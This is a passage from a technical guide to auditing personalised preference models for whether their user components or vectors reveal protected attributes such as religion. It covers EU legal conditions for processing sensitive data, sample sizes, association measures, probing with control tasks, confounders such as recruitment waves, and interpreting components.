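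One exception is explicit consent, which volunteer surveys and panels usually rely on. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act contained another, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch dating app whose developer had to remove bias from its algorithm but could not use the exception, because dating apps were not on the high-risk list. Most general chatbots would not have qualified either.

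The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It covers providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and of all other AI systems and models. They may "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not oblige the newly covered organisations to look for such bias.

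All of the following conditions apply, in addition to the rest of the GDPR:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
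- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

On the first condition, an auditor has a good argument that simulated raters can't show whether real people's choices differ by religion, because such raters reproduce only the associations their designers put in.

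The ban on access by other parties is harder to satisfy. A developer that collects labels under Article 4a apparently can't pass them to an outside auditor, and the article doesn't define "other parties", so it's unclear whether a contractor counts as one. An in-house team could rely on Article 4a, but an outside auditor is probably safer relying on consent and a third party like the one He and colleagues propose.

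Article 4a also may not cover every audit of a preference model. Testing whether a chatbot gives worse answers to one religious group is clearly bias detection, but testing only whether stored vectors reveal religion is closer to a privacy check. A developer running the second kind of test would have to explain how the result would help it find or correct bias.

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, had criticised the draft of the article. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, they supported the wider scope in principle but objected that the draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for others. They also wanted to limit the exception for other systems to cases where the possible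 harm was serious enough, asked for examples of such cases, and warned that it was unclear whether the draft created a duty to look for bias.

The final text meets most of these objections. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council and the European Parliament both restored "strictly necessary". The regulation also rules out a duty for the newly covered organisations and gives tools that assess applications for public permits as an example. However, it has no separate test of how serious the harm must be, and its examples do not include chatbots. *A view from Brussels*, by the privacy association IAPP, reports that joint guidelines from the European Commission and the Board will cover bias detection and may be final by the end of 2026.

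In the meantime, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist based on the old Article 10(5), whose conditions carried over. Its items include whether logs record every access to the sensitive data and every deletion, and whether a statistical analysis shows that the organisation could not have reliably detected the bias without that data.

### How many people to include

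Suppose the auditor wants to know whether membership of three components is associated with membership of two groups. A common measure of association is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a chi-squared test on a table of this size, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real association, the number of people needed is approximately

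n = 9.63 / V²

A weak association of 0.1 therefore takes about 960 people. An association of 0.2 takes about 240, and one of 0.05 takes about 3,850.

An association of 0.1 is weak. If the two groups are equal in size, and so are the three components, the components could contain 37%, 33% and 29% of one group and 29%, 33% and 37% of the other. Someone who used the components to guess people's groups would be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

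The sample size in the formula is the number of people, not the number of comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues' 200 raters from Community Alignment together made tens of thousands of comparisons, but a test on 200 people would reliably detect only associations of about 0.22 or more.

An audit needs a larger sample when the groups differ in size. If one group makes up only 10% of raters, detecting the same difference in percentage points takes about 2,700 people, 270 of them in the smaller group. Recruiting 480 people from each group brings the total back to 960, but the auditor must then reweight the results before describing the whole population. Wrong labels also increase the sample size needed. If the groups are the same size but 20% of the labels in each are wrong at random, an association of 0.1 shrinks to 0.06, which also takes about 2,700 people to detect.

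### What to write down in advance

An auditor who tests enough attributes will find an association by chance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real associations, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing each attribute at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the sample needed to detect an association of 0.1 from 960 to about 1,560.

That correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including those with null results. A written plan should therefore list the attributes, the combinations of attributes to examine, and the way the auditor will group the answers to each question. It should also specify the model version, the object to test, and how to treat people who decline to answer.

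Groups quickly become small when attributes are combined. If the sample contains only 30 older women from a religious minority, and half of them belong to a component, the margin of error on that share is about 18 percentage points either way. He and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of people per group and reporting the uncertainty with every result. The plan should state this minimum so that the auditor can't later drop a group because its result is inconvenient.

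The plan also needs a threshold for concern and a separate one for reassurance. A sample of 960 will miss an association of 0.1 one time in five, so a result that isn't statistically significant does not show that recovery is negligible. The auditor could instead commit to calling recovery negligible only if the whole confidence interval for V lies below a stated value. He et al. found no universal threshold for hiring and suggest that regulators, companies and civil society groups work out suitable ones together. Until preference models have such thresholds, the auditor has to choose one and justify it. The auditor should also give a dated copy of the plan to someone outside the company before anyone links the labels to the user vectors.

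## Measuring whether components track an attribute

Once the auditor has attribute labels for a sample of raters, the simplest measurement is a count of how many members of each group are in each component. Suppose a model has sorted 400 raters, half from group X and half from group Y, into three components:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 110 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
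| Group Y | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 160 | 150 | 90 | 400 |
| Share from X | 69% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| Lift for X | 1.38 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |

### Summarising the table

The chi-squared statistic compares each count with the count to expect if group and component were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Component 1 has 160 raters, so the expected count is 80 from each group. The actual counts of 110 and 50 each contribute 30² / 80, or 11.25. The contributions from all six cells add up to a chi-squared of 40.3. If group and component were unrelated, chi-squared for a table of this shape would exceed 5.99 one time in 20 and reach 40.3 about twice in a billion times, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But chi-squared grows with the sample, so it is a poor measure of how strongly they are related. The same proportions would give 4.0 with 40 raters, which is not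 significant, and 403 with 4,000.

Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(χ² / (n · m))

Here n is the number of people and m is one less than the smaller of the number of groups and the number of components. In the example, V is √(40.3 / 400), or 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.41. V can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With two groups and K components unrelated to group membership, it is around √((K − 1) / n). For 400 raters, that is 0.07 with three components but 0.22 with twenty. An auditor comparing models with different numbers of components could easily mistake this difference for stronger recovery in the larger model.

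Mutual information measures how much knowing the component reduces uncertainty about the group:

I = Σ p(g, k) · log₂[p(g, k) / (p(g) · p(k))]

The sum runs over every group g and component k, and p(g, k) is the share of all raters who belong to both. In the example, the sum is 0.074 bits. Two equal groups start with 1 bit of uncertainty, so knowing a rater's component removes about 7% of it. Because the sum is an average over raters, it can hide severe exposure of a few people. A component with four raters, all from group X, would reveal the group of everyone in it but contribute only 0.01 bits.

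The easiest measure to explain is how often the best guess of a rater's group is right. Guessing X for component 1 and Y for the other two is right for 110 + 100 + 50 raters, or 65%, against a base rate of 50%. Some of that gain may be luck, since the 50 to 40 split in component 3 could easily arise by chance. Accuracy can also fail to show that the components track a small group. If group X were a tenth of the population and spread over the components in the same way, the best guess would always be Y, even though being in component 1 would about double a person's chance of belonging to X, from 10% to 20%.

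Lift is the group's share of a component divided by its share of all raters. Unlike the other figures, it shows which component tracks the attribute. Its maximum depends on the group's size. It is 2 for a group that makes up half the raters and 10 for a group that makes up a tenth. Lift is also very noisy in small components.

### Probing user vectors

For membership probabilities and user vectors, the auditor trains a probe instead of counting. *POLAR* (2026), which presents a method for testing associations in individual users' vectors, cites work from 2016 that already predicted demographics from such vectors. The usual starting point is logistic regression:

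P(person i belongs to X) = σ(b + a(1) · w(i, 1) + … + a(K) · w(i, K))

The w values are the numbers in the person's user vector, and the auditor fits a and b using people whose group is known. The probe works better when membership probabilities near 0 or 1 are converted to log-odds, because 0.95 and 0.999 are almost identical as probabilities but have log-odds of 2.9 and 6.9.

The auditor then scores the probe on people it was not trained on. A common method is to divide the 400 raters into five sets of 80, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until everyone has been tested once. All the data from one person must stay in the same set.

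AUC is a good main score because it doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. With 200 people in each group, a useless probe will score above 0.55 about one time in 25. The auditor can also record −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to each held-out person's true group. Subtracting the average of these values from the entropy of the group base rates gives an estimate, in bits, of how much the vectors reveal about group membership, which is comparable with the 0.074 above. This estimate tends to be low, because a better probe might extract more.

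Plotting the score against the number of labelled people shows how many labels an outsider would need to infer the attribute, which may not be many. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, used the numbers a language model computed for a sentence to identify which of hundreds of authors had written it. They needed 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, and did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods.

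### What to compare the probe with

The auditor first compares the real score with scores from shuffled labels. This means randomly reassigning the group labels among people and repeating the entire procedure, including any tuning, perhaps 1,000 times. If four of the shuffled runs match or beat the real score, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 1,000), or about 0.005.

Shuffling doesn't reveal what the probe has picked up. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this problem for probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. It assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy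 on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this comparison as the way to check a probe.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Accuracy alone is misleading here because the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words.

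Copying this control task directly into an audit would be useless. Suppose the auditor gave each rater a random label. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance only on test words that also appeared in training. If no rater appears in both the training and test sets, every probe will score at chance on the control, however good it is at memorising. (If the auditor computes several vectors per person and lets them fall on both sides of the split, the control will expose the mistake.)

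A useful control task for an audit needs something that training and test raters share, such as the batch of prompts they worked on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a suitable pair of controls for probes that predict whether a language model's internal state, taken partway through its reasoning, will help it solve a task. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had learned more than position.

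For a preference model, the auditor can use batches in place of positions. If a probe can predict a random label assigned to each batch, the user vectors encode which batch each rater worked on. If religious raters were concentrated in a few batches, a probe could then predict religion partly from the batch. The second control shuffles religion labels among the raters within each batch, which preserves each batch's religious make-up. If the probe scores clearly higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, its score must reflect something besides the batch.

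*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language, because the best model for one is a pure memoriser. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, and finds that this needs less tuning of the probe. In the 400-rater example, sending the labels with no other information takes 400 bits. If the sender encodes each label using the component counts so far, starting every count at one, it takes about 380. The mutual information of 0.074 bits per person implies a saving of 30 bits, but learning the pattern takes about 10. This accounting is helpful in small audits, where a complicated probe can easily take more bits to learn than it saves.

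The last baseline is a probe trained on prompts alone. If users write their own prompts, the auditor can summarise the topics each person raised and predict religion from those, ignoring their choices. If this probe has an AUC of 0.70 and a probe on the user vectors has 0.71, the vectors do reveal religion, but people's preferences may have little to do with it. The auditor should also try a probe on the number of comparisons each person made, since membership probabilities become more extreme as comparisons accumulate.

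Eldagla and colleagues used a more drastic control that an auditor could adapt. They reversed each choice in their data with probability one half and refitted the model, whose accuracy on held-out choices fell to chance. If a probe can still predict religion from user vectors fitted to these scrambled choices, the information must come from something other than what people chose, such as which answers each person saw.

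### What a linear probe can miss

Suppose one number in the user vector measures how much a person likes religious language from a chatbot. Half the members of a religious group love it and score 2, while the other half find it presumptuous and score −2. Everyone else scores close to 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression fits a slope of zero and predicts the base rate for everybody. A probe that used the square of the number would separate the groups perfectly.

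Research on concept erasure, which tries to remove an attribute from a model's internal numbers, shows that linear probes can miss an attribute in practice. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, note that methods designed to defeat linear probes leave information that nonlinear probes can still use. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods also failed. After those methods were used to remove gender from short biographies, a nonlinear classifier could still tell men from women within each profession.

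*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect an attribute only weakly across a whole dataset but more strongly within each class of the main task. An auditor could similarly run the probe separately for raters who mostly judged coding answers and raters who mostly judged personal advice.

User vectors are short, so a nonlinear probe doesn't need an enormous sample, but the probe itself should still be small. When Hewitt and Liang shrank their network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it kept its accuracy on the real task, while its accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%.

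A kernel test avoids choosing a classifier at all. Akbari and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

HSIC = trace(K · H · L · H) / n²

In the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the matrix K records how similar each pair of people's user vectors are, L records whether they belong to the same group, and H subtracts the averages. A high HSIC means that people with similar vectors tend to share a group. The auditor compares it with values computed after shuffling the group labels. With a suitable similarity measure and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if vector and group are independent. With real samples, the test relies on the relationship being fairly smooth, so it can miss an intricate one. HSIC also doesn't measure how accurately anyone could guess a person's group.

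### Checking that the result is not an accident of fitting

Component 1 in one training run may be component 3 in the next, because the numbering is arbitrary. Cramér's V, mutual information and best-guess accuracy don't depend on the numbering, so the auditor can compare them across runs. To check whether two runs group the same raters together, the auditor can use the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of raters whom both runs put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

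Another problem with user vectors is that different components and weights can produce the same predictions. This doesn't affect a plain logistic regression on the whole vector, but it does affect a probe that penalizes large weights. It also affects k-means clustering, because rewriting the vectors changes the distances between people. The safest solution is to choose a fixed set of answers, compute every person's score for each, and use those scores instead of the vector. Eldagla and colleagues follow the same principle by reporting each rater's complete scoring function instead of the individual components.

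To check stability, they split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted the shared scoring function to each. Compared as lists of 4,096 numbers, the two functions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. But their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and both functions predicted the second half's choices about equally well. An auditor who compared only the lists of numbers would have wrongly concluded that the model was unstable.

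Unfinished training can also look like instability. Ten runs from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 after 1,500 training steps, as if there were several distinct solutions, but 0.9999 after 10,000 steps.

High stability can be misleading too. The individual raters' scoring functions were also almost identical across seeds, but only because each was nearly a copy of the shared function. An auditor should therefore subtract the shared part before checking whether raters' vectors are stable.

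The finding should also hold for different numbers of components, although some loss of quality is normal. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) clustered 30 simulated users who had each labelled 50 clips of robot movement as good or bad. They used the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how well the clusters matched the users' true preferences. The score fell from 0.64 with two clusters to 0.54 with five. When they instead fitted a separate neural network to each user and clustered the results, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.12. They warn that a cluster with few users tends to overfit, which disrupts the next round of assignments.

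If V is 0.32 in the deployed model but below 0.1 in nine retrained versions, the training method doesn't reliably recover the attribute. But the company still holds the deployed vectors, and if a probe predicts held-out people's religion from them, those people are exposed. The auditor should report both results.

### Several attributes and their combinations

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, as in the earlier example of testing ten attributes at the 0.5% level. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* shows its effects on simulated data. Without the correction, tests on clusters that didn't differ found differences far more than 5% of the time. The correction reduced this rate to 5% or less but also made the tests miss more real differences.

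The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when attributes overlap, as religion and ethnicity often do. A less strict approach is to shuffle the labels between people while keeping each person's set together, so that the attributes stay correlated. The auditor records the smallest p-value across all attributes in each shuffle, and accepts a result from the unshuffled data only if its p-value is lower than 95% of these minimums.

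Testing attributes one at a time can miss a pattern in their combinations. Suppose a component contains 60% each of older women and younger men but 40% each of younger women and older men, and all four groups are the same size. The component then contains half of women, men, older people and younger people, so separate tests of sex and age would show no difference.

Two sexes, three age bands and four religious groups make 24 combinations, so with five components the auditor has 120 shares to examine. At the 5% level, about six would look significant by chance. It is better to start with a single test of the whole 24-by-5 table against shuffled labels, and to examine individual cells only if that test finds an association. One precedent for the minimum group size is *LOGAN* (2020), a method that looks for clusters of text on which a model performs worse for one group than another, and ignores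 any cluster with fewer than 20 examples from either group.

### A cautionary example: job matching

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) reports a study close to the audit described here, and its results show what can go wrong with small clusters. Each of 837 American crowdworkers made 20 choices between two imaginary AI systems, after seeing the systems' predictions of which job applicants would be hired. The researchers used a model of the same form as Bradley–Terry to estimate from these choices how much weight each person gave to seven measures of accuracy and fairness. They grouped people by their weights with k-means and used lift to compare the clusters with demographic attributes.

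Two clusters, A and B, contained 89% of the participants. The other three had 41, 29 and 22 people. Yokota and Nakao treated a lift above 1.25 or below 0.75 as a sign of association. By that rule, clusters D and E were associated with being non-White, with lifts of 1.88 and 1.65. They found no association between any cluster and gender or political affiliation.

The counts behind the lifts are small. Cluster D had 6 non-White members out of 29, when about 3 would be expected, and a count of 6 or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Cluster E had 4 out of 22, and a count of 4 or more would occur by chance about 22% of the time. If 3 of the 6 non-White members of cluster D had been White, its lift would have been 0.97.

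The fixed thresholds make this worse. If 29 of these participants are drawn at random to form a cluster, the lift for non-White people stays between 0.75 and 1.25 only if the cluster contains exactly three non-White people. Chance alone would produce an apparent association with race about three times in four. In a random cluster the size of A, which has 377 people, this would happen about 2% of the time.

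Across the whole table, there is little evidence that race and cluster are associated. Chi-squared for race across the five clusters is 5.2 (p ≈ 0.26), and Cramér's V is 0.08, barely above the 0.07 expected by chance. Yokota and Nakao calculated 85 lifts, so some large ones were almost inevitable. They warn that cluster E's figures need cautious interpretation because of its size, but state that being non-White raises the likelihood of belonging to cluster D by more than 1.8 times.

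The null result for politics is uncertain for cluster E. Half of the cluster were Democrats, close to the overall 49%, but with 22 people the margin of error is 21 percentage points either way, so the true lift could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.45. The evidence for a null result is stronger in the two large clusters, where 48% and 50% were Democrats and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points.

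The small clusters may not be real types of people. Estimates of seven weights from 20 choices are noisy, and k-means tends to put extreme estimates in small clusters of their own. Yokota and Nakao don't report whether clusters C, D and E reappear when the analysis uses only half of each person's choices. An auditor with similar results should run that check before looking at anyone's race.

### Scanning for badly served clusters first

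An unsupervised bias scan reverses the usual order by first finding clusters of people whom a system treats badly, without using protected attributes, and then checking who is in them.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* applied such a scan to the system that selected students for checks on their grants. The outcome was whether the system rated a student as high risk. The scan starts with all students in one cluster, then repeatedly takes the cluster in which the outcome varies most and splits it in two by the students' other characteristics. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has an average outcome as bad as or worse than the old cluster's.

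With 214,599 students, the scan produced three clusters, in which the system had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. The researchers then used national statistics to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters had a non-European migration background. The lift in the worst-treated cluster was therefore about 2, not much higher than in Yokota and Nakao's cluster D, but it was based on 35,042 people, compared with 29 in cluster D.

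A scan searches for differences, so testing the differences it finds on the same data would exaggerate them. The researchers therefore ran the scan on 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. In their simulations, testing without this split produced apparent bias where none existed.

An auditor could adapt the method to a preference model by measuring how often the model mispredicts each person's held-out choices and splitting people into clusters by their user vectors. The auditor would then need to collect protected attributes only for the cluster with the highest error rate and a comparison sample.

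However, a scan can't rule out recovery, because a model could encode everyone's religion and still predict all groups' choices equally well, leaving the scan nothing to find. The Dutch case was also unusually easy, because the system used only three characteristics and the scan formed its clusters from the same three. The researchers stress that a scan is only a starting point, and that human experts must decide whether a difference is unlawful discrimination.

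### Reporting the result

A reader should be able to recalculate the main figures, so the report needs the full table of counts wherever the groups are large enough to publish safely. It should also state:

- the model version, and whether the auditor tested clusters, probabilities or user vectors
- Cramér's V or the probe's AUC on held-out people, with a confidence interval
- the scores of the shuffled labels, the control task and the probe on prompts alone
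- the range of results across random seeds and numbers of components
- every attribute and combination tested, including those with null results.

If the auditor finds no association, the report must state the weakest association the audit would probably have detected. An audit of 400 people with two groups and three components has an 80% chance of detecting a Cramér's V of about 0.16. If the groups are equal in size and so are the components, an association that strong would let someone guess a person's group from their component correctly about 56% of the time. The confidence interval matters too, because an observed V of 0.05 in this sample is compatible with a true value as high as 0.13.

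Probes have no such simple formula, but the auditor can find the smallest detectable association by planting one. The auditor gives people artificial group labels that depend on their real user vectors to a known degree, then weakens the dependence until the probe detects it in only 80% of trials. Eldagla and colleagues planted only large signals in PRISM, so their test didn't show how weak a signal their method could detect. An auditor who finds nothing should write, for example, "we would probably have detected an AUC of 0.58 or more, and did not", rather than "the model does not encode religion".

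## Telling group identity apart from other causes

If an audit finds that members of group X are over-represented in component 1, the component may reflect something those people prefer, or another difference between the groups, such as when the company recruited them.

| Rival cause | How it could link a group to a component | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment batch | The company recruited the groups at different times and changed the pay, instructions or prompts in between | Groups within each batch |
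| Language | The groups judged answers in different languages, and the chatbot writes some languages better than others | Groups within each language |
| Country | The groups live in different countries with different tastes | Groups within each country |
| Topics raised | One group asks more about certain topics, and answers on those topics differ in length or tone | Choices on identical prompts |
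| Model that wrote the responses | The groups saw answers by different AI models, each with its own style | Choices between the same models' answers |
| Time spent | One group hurried and picked answers that were easy to skim | Raters who took similar amounts of time |

These comparisons work only where the groups overlap. In the English-language part of Community Alignment, all the Indo-Aryan and Dravidian annotators were in India, and all the white, Black and Hispanic annotators were in the United States. An auditor couldn't use that data to tell whether a component tracks being white or being American, but could compare Indo-Aryan with Dravidian annotators.

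Language can be just as hard to separate from country. For a survey of 15,000 people published with the dataset, Zhang and colleagues showed answers in French to people in France, in Italian to people in Italy, and so on. They used two languages only in India, where half the participants read Hindi and half read English. But that split followed people's own language preferences, which probably vary with education and region. The survey does suggest that country matters less than one might expect, since on everyday prompts, preferences for traditional or secular answers varied a lot within each country but little between countries.

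Prompt topic is hard to separate from group identity mainly when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche subjects, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. They simulated raters who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often each rater's prompts matched that goal. When the match was perfect, the training data had no comparisons in which raters judged prompts that matched the other goal, and no statistical adjustment can make up for that gap. Three kinds of reward model all scored below 55% at predicting those missing judgments, even though the models were given each rater's goal.

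Topic can also be a result of group identity rather than a separate explanation. If religious people ask about prayer because they are religious, religion affects the user vector partly through their prompts. Comparing raters on identical prompts then tests only whether their choices reveal religion beyond what their prompts already reveal. An auditor should report the association both with and without adjusting for prompts.

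### Less educated raters, or the second wave?

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* contains a real case of this problem. In that 2026 paper, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, of the University of Amsterdam and Google DeepMind, measured how much reward models memorise individual comparisons. They used a quantity called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation of a pair = P(correct | pair in training data) − P(correct | pair held out)

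P(correct) is the average probability the models give to the answer the rater chose. Suppose models that trained on a pair give that answer a probability of 0.95, and models that never saw the pair give it 0.85. The difference is only 0.10, because the models could mostly predict the choice from other data. If the models that never saw the pair gave it 0.55 instead, the difference would be 0.40, and the models that trained on it would have had to memorise the choice.

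For each of PRISM and Community Alignment, the researchers trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of raters. Each rater's comparisons were in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation of each pair from features of the answers and the rater, and measured how much each feature contributed.

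In Community Alignment, facts about the rater were the second most important type of feature, after the strength of the preference. This was mostly because the reward models did much worse on held-out choices by annotators with no more than a secondary education. The models had no information about anyone's education. Verhoeven and colleagues checked whether these annotators wrote worse English or raised different topics, and found no difference. They did find a large difference in recruitment, since almost all of these annotators came from a second wave, which was meant to bring in less educated people:

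| Share of all annotators | At most secondary | Some post-secondary | Post-secondary graduate | Graduate study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 2% | 6% | 42% | 37% |
| Wave 2 | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The paper attributes the result to memorisation of an artefact of how the dataset was built. That may be right, but education and wave coincide too closely to separate their effects in this data. Of about 770 annotators, only about 15 with less education were in wave 1, and only about 8 with more education were in wave 2. A percentage based on 15 people can have a margin of error of 25 points.

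Carelessness is another possible explanation. If second-wave raters chose more randomly, models would predict their held-out choices badly and would have to memorise their training choices, even if these raters had no distinctive tastes. An auditor could check by training a model on some second-wave raters and testing it on others. This model should predict their choices better than a model trained on the first wave if second-wave raters share a taste, but not if they are merely careless.

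The finding is also not a case of recovery, because these reward models had no user vectors. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causes, and their features explained only about a third of the variation in memorisation in Community Alignment. Still, if the second wave has distinctive tastes, a model with several components might well fit a separate component to it. That component would predict education even if education had nothing to do with those tastes.

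To separate the two causes, someone would have to recruit graduates through the second wave's procedure and less educated people through the first wave's.

### The 400 raters in two waves

The same problem could explain the earlier example, in which component 1 contained 110 of the 200 raters from group X and 50 of the 200 from group Y. Suppose the company recruited these people in two waves. Wave 1 had 150 raters from group X and 50 from group Y, and wave 2 had the reverse. Component 1 took 70% of wave 1 and 10% of wave 2, whichever group people belonged to:

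| In component 1 | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Both waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 105 of 150 (70%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Group Y | 35 of 50 (70%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The totals are the same as before, with a 30-percentage-point gap between the groups, but within each wave the gap is zero. The totals alone can't show this, because they would be the same if component 1 contained 55% of group X and 25% of group Y in both waves, in which case wave would explain none of the gap.

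Shuffling the group labels within each wave, as in the control for prompt batches, formally tests whether group matters once wave is fixed. If it doesn't, the real number of group X members in component 1 should be close to the shuffled counts, which average about 110, with 95% between 103 and 117. The real count is 110, as wave alone predicts.

The result shows that group made no difference to how likely raters from the same wave were to end up in component 1. But this does not keep raters' group membership private. Anyone who sees that a rater is in component 1 can still infer a 69% chance that the rater belongs to group X, up from 50%, because the component is associated with the wave and the wave with the group. An observer who already knew the wave would learn nothing more about the group from the component, but would already have a 75% chance of guessing the group correctly.

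The explanation matters for people outside the dataset. If component 1 reflects instructions that only wave 1 received, it may not help predict the group of a future user who never saw them, but if it reflects a taste that is more common in group X, it probably will. Testing the finished components on a newly recruited panel would show which is the case.

Adjusting for wave can also hide a real effect. In Community Alignment, the company ran the second wave to recruit less educated people, so comparing raters within each wave removes most of the variation in education and any effect it had. A gap that disappears within waves is convincing evidence against a group effect only if both groups are well represented in each wave, as they are among the 400 raters.

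### Which AI wrote the responses

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 AI models had written the answers. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models favoured answers in the style of certain AI models and had to memorise cases where raters rejected those answers. A user vector fitted to PRISM could therefore partly reflect which AI models' styles a person likes.

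A component that seems to track birthplace, or a preference for a particular model, might instead track a preference for brevity. PRISM participants born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than average, and those born in another ranked Llama-2-7b lower than average. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to look for short written principles that would reproduce these choices. The principles for the first group suggested that its members liked concise answers, while those for the second were often about wanting more detail.

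The evidence for this is thin. Findeis and colleagues used 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, too few to test the principles on held-out data. They warn that several sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and that someone could pick whichever one supports a prejudice about a group.

### Finding out what a component rewards

The most direct way to interpret a component is to look at the pairs where it disagrees with the others. The auditor calculates, for each held-out pair, how much more component 1 favours answer A than the other components do, then reads the 50 pairs with the largest differences. If nearly all of them contrast a long answer with a short one, religion is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

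The individual components of a blended model have no fixed meaning, so Eldagla and colleagues recommend finding the main directions in which raters' complete scoring functions differ, and interpreting those instead.

In a prompt-dependent mixture like MiCRo, the auditor can read the prompts on which each component has the most weight. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, had a language model describe the top 20 prompts for each component. A second language model then judged whether 200 other prompts fitted the description, and the researchers correlated these judgements with the component's actual weights. For MiCRo, the average correlation was only 0.15. Its components had almost equal weights on every prompt, and none outperformed the others on its supposed speciality, so any names for them would have meant little. When the researchers changed the training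 to favour a few distinct components per prompt, the correlation rose to 0.38. Even then, the components mostly specialised in tasks, such as solving competition mathematics problems or summarising a text.

#### Naming features with sparse autoencoders

Reading pairs by hand is slow, and readers may see the patterns they hope to find. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automated the process with a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the two answers in each pair. The autoencoder learned 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. One language model named each feature from five examples, and another checked the name against 300 more. The researchers then estimated how each feature affected people's choices, controlling for answer length. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34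 percentage points less often. An auditor could run the same analysis on a component's scores instead of people's choices.

The features also support Zhang and colleagues' finding that PRISM's answers seldom differ in values. The PRISM features were mostly about style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with a question at all, whereas more of the Community Alignment features concerned content and values.

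Finding no religious feature doesn't prove that a component ignores religion. The named features captured only 67% of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved, so a religious signal could be in the remaining third. The names may also depend on technical choices. When Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method using a different language model's internal numbers, they had difficulty reproducing the published features and often got several with nearly identical descriptions.

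*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the features into the reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe them from the texts that activate them. One feature responds to ethical themes like privacy and respect. When Wang and colleagues tested this design, the descriptions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the features' activity, compared with 0.21 for the method of Movva and colleagues. Wang and colleagues were comparing both with their own method, so an auditor should repeat the test rather than rely on these figures.

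#### Decomposed reward directions

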